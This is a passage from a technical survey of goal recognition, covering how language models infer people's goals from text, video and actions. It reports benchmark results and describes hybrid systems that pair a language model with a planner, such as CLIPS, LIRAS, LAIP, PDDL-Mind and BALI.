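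Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on the hospital conversations, while fine-tuning often worked better in SAGA. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. SAGA has over 6,000 sets of annotations, but the 80% of the hospital data used for training was only 23 conversations. That left about five conversations for testing the fine-tuned models in each of three runs, so their scores are very rough.

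GPT-3.5 still had trouble working out who had which goal. Without examples, it often misidentified shared goals even when given the best prompt. With examples, it attributed a goal to someone other than the speaker only when the prompt was written like a story, and that prompt also made it invent conversation turns.

Newer models do well on some simpler questions about groups. In *SoMi-ToM* (2025), which uses videos of several agents interacting, Qwen2.5-VL answered every multiple-choice question about goals correctly, as did the human participants. These were the easiest questions in the test, so the result doesn't show that a model can follow several people's goals through a conversation.

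### Goals behind tips and warnings

How-to articles state their goal in the title, so they provide many examples with known answers. *PARADISE* (Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin, 2024) used wikiHow articles to test models. In the main task, a model was given a goal and chose which of four warnings or tips belonged to it. The paper also tested the reverse, choosing among four goals for a single warning or tip. For example, "wear long sleeves when you plan on frying food" belongs to the goal of avoiding oil splatter.

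| Model | Choosing the warning | Choosing the tip | Choosing the goal from a warning | Choosing the goal from a tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 93.7% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.2% | 88.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

DeBERTa, a small relative of BERT, beat GPT-4 on the original task but lost its lead when the researchers reversed the question. It had apparently been trained only to choose warnings and tips. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a narrower skill than it seems to, even with tens of thousands of examples.

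The models also get some answers by matching words. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed words that a goal shared with a warning or tip in the original task, accuracy fell by 5 to 15% for the prompted models and by 15 to 20% for the fine-tuned ones.

### Everyday goals seen through smart glasses

More recent tests use video of everyday life. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced the WAGIBench benchmark in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They had 348 people wear camera glasses and act out short scripts, which produced 3,477 recordings. In one script, a person puts an object in a recycling bin and then looks at a different kind of object. The person's goal is to look up whether the second object is recyclable. Because the researchers wrote the scripts, they knew the goal in each recording.

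Models received the video, a transcript of any speech, the contents of apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of earlier recordings. In the multiple-choice version, they chose among four goals. If the right answer was "search how to train a dog to sit", a similar wrong answer might be "search how to take care of a tree", and a dissimilar one might be to play a guided meditation.

On a smaller set of questions that required only video and sound, people answered 93% correctly and the best model 84% when the wrong options were similar to the correct one. When the wrong options were dissimilar, people answered 97% correctly and the best model 91%.

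In the free-text version, models wrote the goal themselves. Another language model compared each answer with the true goal and the script, then scored it 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. The next table shows results for all the recordings.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Average free-text score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.6% | 0.50 |
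| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5% | 0.25 |

Veerabadran and colleagues take GPT-4.1's score to mean that the model produces relevant goals only 55% of the time. But borderline goals earn half a point, so the share of answers that were at least borderline relevant could be higher.

### Why free-text scores differ

Lucky guesses explain little of the gap between the two columns. If GPT-4.1 knew the answer to 84% of the multiple-choice questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 88%. A more important reason is that the options show what kind of goal to look for and how specific to be, and the model only has to pick the best of four. If the options for Ana were baking a cake, repairing a bicycle and planning a trip, the eggs alone would be enough to identify the right answer.

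The difficulty of a multiple-choice question about goals depends on its wrong answers. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) contains multiple-choice questions about the goals, beliefs and next actions of people wearing cameras. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the answers from written descriptions of the videos, and the researchers checked them. For questions about goals, the wrong answers were other goals the person could plausibly have had. For questions about beliefs and next actions, the wrong answers were all compatible with the person's true goal, so ruling them out required closer attention to detail.

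Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark in *Video-Only ToM*. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 86% of goals correctly, close to the human score of 88 to 89%. But it identified only 47% of beliefs and 40% of next actions correctly, while people scored over 70% on both.

Liu and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words. Two language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The goals Gemini inferred were true in 75.5% of cases, but both true and informative in only 20.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share that were both was 9.4%, although it had scored 86.9% on the multiple-choice questions.

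A vague answer such as "Ana wants to prepare something" has the same weakness as a long list of candidate goals, because it is almost certainly true but not very useful. Precision penalizes long lists, but a free-text test needs a separate measure of how informative each answer is.

Free-text answers are hard to score because a model can give a good answer that differs from the expected one. Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether their judge ranked pairs of proposed goals as human raters did. Its rankings matched theirs 76.8% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75.2%). Matching each free-text answer to the nearest multiple-choice option gave the raters' ranking only 67.8% of the time. Because the raters disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, small differences between models' free-text scores may mean little.

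Outside a test, a recognizer may also have to decide whether there is any goal to report. A multiple-choice test in which one option is always right can't measure this ability. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests it with records of what people do on their screens, some of which are only background noise. GPT-5.2 found 84.5% of the users' intentions, compared with 89.7% for people. But the best model's overall score was only 28, compared with 90 for people, mainly because models kept reporting intentions that weren't there.

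Models released in late 2026 still have difficulty when they must infer what someone means. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks such as adding groceries to an online shopping cart. On average, the models completed 86.1% of tasks when the instructions were explicit, but 64.2% when the request depended on something in a video, such as the tortillas the user was holding. In a version with live video, the best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, completed 87% and the weakest 39%. These figures measure more than goal recognition, because the users still stated a request and a model could fail by misreading the video or misusing the website.

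## Combining a language model with a planner

Everyday text does not include the candidate goals and action model that a planner needs. A language model can write both, and a planner can then do the cost calculations that language models often get wrong. Since 2024, researchers have built several recognizers that divide the work roughly this way.

### Three jobs

Bayes' rule, which the 2010 cost-based method also uses, separates goal recognition into tasks that can be divided between a language model and a planner. It multiplies each goal's prior probability P(G) by P(O | G), the probability of the observations given that goal. A recognizer therefore needs a list of candidate goals, a prior for each, and a judgement of how well the observed actions fit each one.

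In the story of Ana, who buys flour, eggs and candles, a language model could list "make pancakes" and "bake a birthday cake" as possible goals. Pancakes might have the higher prior because people make them more often, but the candles fit only the cake. A planner can't propose either goal, but it can judge how well a long series of actions fits a goal by comparing plan costs.

### CLIPS and ambiguous instructions

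*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, which infers a person's goal from their actions and words. Its main test is a grid puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems. Locked doors need a key of the same colour, and a robot can help by fetching keys or opening doors. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when the puzzle has three red keys.

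The researchers supply the four candidate goals, with equal priors. CLIPS then does the following for each goal:

1. A planner works out how the person and the robot could reach the goal together. It estimates the cost Q of reaching the goal after each possible action, and gives that action a probability proportional to exp(−β · Q).
2. The program looks at the next few planned actions, keeps the important ones, such as picking up a key, and selects some at random. These form a command, for example "the robot hands over key 2".
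3. A language model, prompted with a few pairs of commands and matching sentences, computes how likely the person's actual sentence is given the command. The program adds this up over all the commands c that the plan π could produce, which gives the probability of the utterance u: P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π).
4. The program multiplies the goal's probability by P(u | π) and by the probability of the person's actions under the plan, then rescales the results.

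The language model here only scores how well the person's words fit a plan that the planner has already made; it doesn't name the goal. As an invented example, suppose the person's actions have a probability of 0.6 if they want the yellow gem and 0.2 if they want the blue one, and their sentence has a probability of 0.3 if they want the yellow gem and 0.1 if they want the blue one. The actions alone give the yellow gem a probability of 75%, as does the sentence alone. Together they give it 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02), or 90%.

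CLIPS excludes the robot's own actions from the evidence it uses to infer the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had not moved yet might infer from its own inaction that the person has a goal they need no help with.

The main test had 30 puzzles. For comparison, 100 people each judged 15 of them.

| Recognizer | Probability of the true goal | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
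| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, did little better than chance. The comparison put GPT-4V at a disadvantage, because it had to read the maze from a single picture of the last moment, while CLIPS received an exact symbolic description and people watched an animation. The better evidence for combining sources is that CLIPS did much worse when it used only the actions or only the instruction. In a simulated household, CLIPS likewise gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, while the two reduced versions gave it 0.37 and 0.25.

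Newer language models still do poorly on this kind of request without a planner. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses written household scenes in which a person does several things and then asks a robot for an object. When prompted for the person's goal before the robot's actions, GPT-5 found the right object in 81% of cases if the request was literal, and in 18% if the model had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions. Adding generated pictures and descriptions of each action made no significant difference. No one appears to have tested CLIPS on these scenes.

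### A planning model written on the spot

CLIPS requires researchers to write the PDDL model and the list of goals. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that uses a language model for this work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a description of the rules, writes the PDDL domain and the possible goals, and translates the pictures one grid cell at a time. A planner then computes how well the actions fit each goal.

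They tested it on five versions of the gem puzzle with different rules. The figures are correlations with people's ratings of how likely each gem was, so they measure agreement with people, not accuracy.

| System | Ordinary rules | Reusable keys | Two players | Average of five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gemini with the same PDDL model, no planner | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
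| OpenAI o3, no planner | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The planner greatly helped Gemini, which wrote usable planning models but couldn't draw the right conclusions from them. It helped o3, a model that reasons at length, much less. GPT-4V's failure a year earlier is therefore weak evidence of what reasoning models can do on such puzzles.

The biggest gap between LIRAS and o3 came when one key could open several doors. In one puzzle, this rule meant the key the person was heading for would give access to a second gem. People and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely to be the person's goal, while o3 and the other language models still favoured one.

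### LAIP and the value of separate questions

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, introduced LAIP. Despite its name, it contains no planner. The language model does all three jobs, but in separate steps:

1. It writes a list of hypotheses about what the person wants and can give each one a prior.
2. For each hypothesis in turn, it reasons about what a person with that preference would do next, and gives each possible action a probability.
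3. Once the person has acted, Bayes' rule updates the hypotheses. Either an ordinary program or the language model does the arithmetic.

In the first test, a person passes an open Chinese restaurant on the way to a Japanese one, gets close enough to see that it is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. Mexican food was also available. The obvious explanation is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. To infer this, a recognizer has to consider what the person could see at each point.

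With GPT-4o, 20 hypotheses and equal priors, LAIP gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. Step-by-step prompting gave it 11.9%, and a plain prompt gave it 1.2%, below its 5% prior. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the probability from LAIP dropped to 0.3%.

A second test used ten different routes and compared the answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. The table gives the correlations for three of the seven language models.

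| Language model | LAIP, program does the arithmetic | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | LAIP in one prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

For GPT-4o, nearly all of the gain came from breaking the problem into LAIP's steps, and it made little difference whether the model or a program did the arithmetic. The weaker models also needed a program to do the arithmetic.

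Judging each hypothesis separately also helps when the person has little choice. If every hypothesis predicts that someone in a town with only fast food will eat fast food, that meal is no evidence for any of them. In an invented story, a woman called Alice eats four lunches. She chooses Thai food once, but the other times her choice is limited, for example because she is ill or in a town with only fast food. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37% to Thai and Indian food, two of her real preferences. A plain prompt gave them 5% and led mostly to the conclusion that she likes plain, cheap or comforting food.

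The next action was easy to predict in these situations. In blocks world, the language model would have to work out how each action changes the length of the remaining plan, which is what a planner computes. LAIP also calls the language model separately for each hypothesis at each step. With 20 hypotheses, a Dock-Worker Robots plan of average length (52 actions) would take over 1,000 calls.

### PDDL-Mind and state tracking

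Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on 300 questions about goals from the MMToM-QA benchmark. Each question describes a person looking for something in a flat and offers two possible goals. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 74.0% for people and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so something was consistently misleading it.

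Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, argue that much of the difficulty in theory-of-mind benchmarks is keeping track of what has happened. In their system, PDDL-Mind, the language model translates the starting situation and the actions into PDDL, using a small domain the researchers wrote in advance. A program then carries out the actions one at a time, ignoring impossible ones, and records what the person has seen after each. The language model answers the question from this record. The table shows accuracy on goal questions from MMToM-QA.

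| Language model | Step-by-step prompt | PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.0% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 89.0% |

Across all MMToM-QA questions, including some about beliefs, GPT-4o scored 61.4% with the ordinary prompt. Translating the story into PDDL actions raised the score to 77.4%, and having the program track the state raised it to 88.3%. When GPT-4o also had to write the PDDL domain, it scored 74.9%.

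The gain is large, but it may not come from state tracking alone. The record also directs the model to the right evidence, because it lists every object the person has seen, which is often the main clue in these questions. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may reflect how well their domain suits the benchmarks.

PDDL-Mind doesn't compute plan costs, so the language model still has to judge how well the actions fit each goal. In one case, Karen opens a microwave with a bag of chips in it, then closes it again. GPT-4o had a correct record of this but still answered that she wanted the chips, even though someone who wanted them would have taken them. Of 40 wrong answers the researchers examined, 27 were reasoning errors like this one and 13 came from a faulty record.

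The program would also need changes to handle traces with gaps. If an earlier action is missing from the trace, a later action that really happened can look impossible, and the program would discard it.

### Open-ended goals in a shared kitchen

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system for a robot that helps a person cook in a well-stocked kitchen, where the person could be making almost any dish. The person might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and put water on to boil. A language model uses the request and the actions so far to propose dishes and score how well each one fits. It adds and removes dishes as the person continues.

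In BALI, the language model lists the goals and judges the actions. The planner looks a few actions ahead to choose how the robot should help, which differs from the planner's role in CLIPS.

The robot can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough. It does so if

H > C · log n, where H = −Σ p(g) · log p(g)

Here n is the number of plausible goals, p(g) is the probability of goal g, and H is the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty. C is the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. If all n goals are equally likely, H equals log n and the robot asks as soon as C is below 1. It chooses the question that should reduce H the most. With four equally likely pasta dishes, two with red sauce and two with white, asking about the sauce would rule out two of them.

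Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance.

| Method | Steps at which the top goal was right | Unneeded steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

Combining words and actions made the robot much more helpful but hardly improved its top guess about the goal. That improvement came from the robot's questions, about two per session, which a recognizer that can only watch could not ask. The simulated cooks made no mistakes, so the test doesn't cover detours or changes of mind.

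### Goals written as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also starts without a fixed list of goals, but uses a planner to evaluate the proposed ones. A robot sees a task done one to three times and must then do it in a new scene. Each candidate goal is a short Python program. For example, a program might find all the utensils in a scene and require the robot to put them upright in a pot, in order of size.

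1. A model that accepts images and text proposes several programs.
2. The system runs each program on the demonstrated scene to get a specific goal, and rejects the program if the demonstration doesn't achieve that goal.
3. A planner looks for other ways to achieve the same goal and estimates a cost F for each. F is low if there are many cheap ways to carry out a plan. The probability of the demonstrated plan is exp(−β · F) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the plans found.
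4. The model receives the scores, along with the reasons for any failures, and proposes better programs.

Suppose someone takes a mug to the sink before putting it on a coaster. With a fixed list of goals, the detour counts against "the mug is on the coaster". A language model can propose "the mug goes to the sink, then on the coaster", which makes the same actions efficient. But a complicated enough goal can explain any detour, so the system can also apply a prior that favours simple programs.

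The opposite problem is a goal that is too vague. Both "the mug is on the coaster" and "the mug is on the coaster and stays upright" fit a demonstration in which the mug stays upright throughout. The system estimates what fraction of the efficient ways to achieve the vaguer goal also meet the extra condition. If only 5% do, the demonstration is about 20 times as likely under the more specific goal.

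Zandonati and colleagues compared the system with a version in which the model checked its own programs without the planner's scores. In simulated object-arrangement tasks, the full system succeeded in 58.9% of new scenes after three demonstrations, and the reduced version in 22.4%. After one demonstration, the figures were 30.4% and 18.7%. On a real robot arm, the full system found the right program for three of four tasks, while the reduced version found none. Four tasks is a very small sample, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger simulation.

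### Who sets the priors?

The next table shows how these systems divide the three jobs.

| System | Lists the goals | Sets the priors | Judges the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | Researchers | Equal | Planner |
| LIRAS | Language model | Equal | Planner |
| LAIP | Language model | Equal in the main tests | Language model |
| PDDL-Mind | Benchmark | Not separate | Language model, after a program tracks the state |
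| BALI | Language model | Not separate | Language model |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning | Language model | Mostly implicit in what the model proposes | Planner |

Hardly any of the work on these six systems tests a language model's priors on their own. This is surprising, because language models have general knowledge about what people usually want, which planners lack. An obvious experiment would be to ask a language model for P(G) before showing it any actions, then multiply the answer by P(O | G) from the 2010 method. No one appears to have tried this on the public goal recognition benchmark or run any of the six systems on it.

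If the language model is given the actions before it sets the priors, the recognizer counts the same evidence twice. Actions that favour one goal by 3 to 1 would then seem to favour it by 9 to 1.

### Missing goals, wrong translations and slow planning

If the language model never proposes the true goal, no later step can recover it. If the model proposes it in 80% of problems and the planner then ranks it first in 90% of those, accuracy is 72%. Letting the model revise its list helps, as in Rational Inverse Reasoning, but only if the planner can express the goal. The robot planner in that work could pick up, move and place objects, so it could not represent pouring. In the story about Alice's lunches, LAIP's list included a cuisine "completely unexpected and unknown to you", which had a final probability of 6%. A catch-all like this can indicate that the list is missing something, but it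 is hard to say which actions it predicts.

Translation errors are harder to notice. LIRAS keeps generating PDDL until the whole system runs, which catches broken code but not a wrong rule that still runs. In one of PDDL-Mind's failures, David opens and closes one kitchen cabinet and is about to open another. GPT-4o had labelled the first cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program recorded only that David walked over to it. The model then had to infer his goal from a record that didn't show he had looked inside.

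Some translation errors don't change which goal is more likely. Suppose a language model translates the four-block example with A on the table at the start instead of on C. Before the agent can take A off C, the plan must have the agent put it there. This makes the plans that contain the observations longer for both goals, and after four actions the 2010 method still gives goal 1 a probability of 0.88. But translating Stack B A as Stack B C has the same effect as the misread camera image described earlier, and makes goal 2 the likely one.

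Adding a planner also brings back the long running times that language models avoid. CLIPS considers every combination of goal, plan and command, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this stops working once there are too many. An open-ended list of goals makes the problem worse, because each new proposal needs its own plans. If a language model proposed 20 goals and replaced them all twice, the 2010 method would need 120 planner runs. Rational Inverse Reasoning needs many sample movements for each plan, which it computes in parallel on graphics processors. Leaving the judging to a language model can also be slow. BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step on a real robot while looking only two actions ahead. A system could save time by running the planner only when the language model is unsure, as *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* does with a neural network, but this requires confidence scores that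 reliably identify mistakes.
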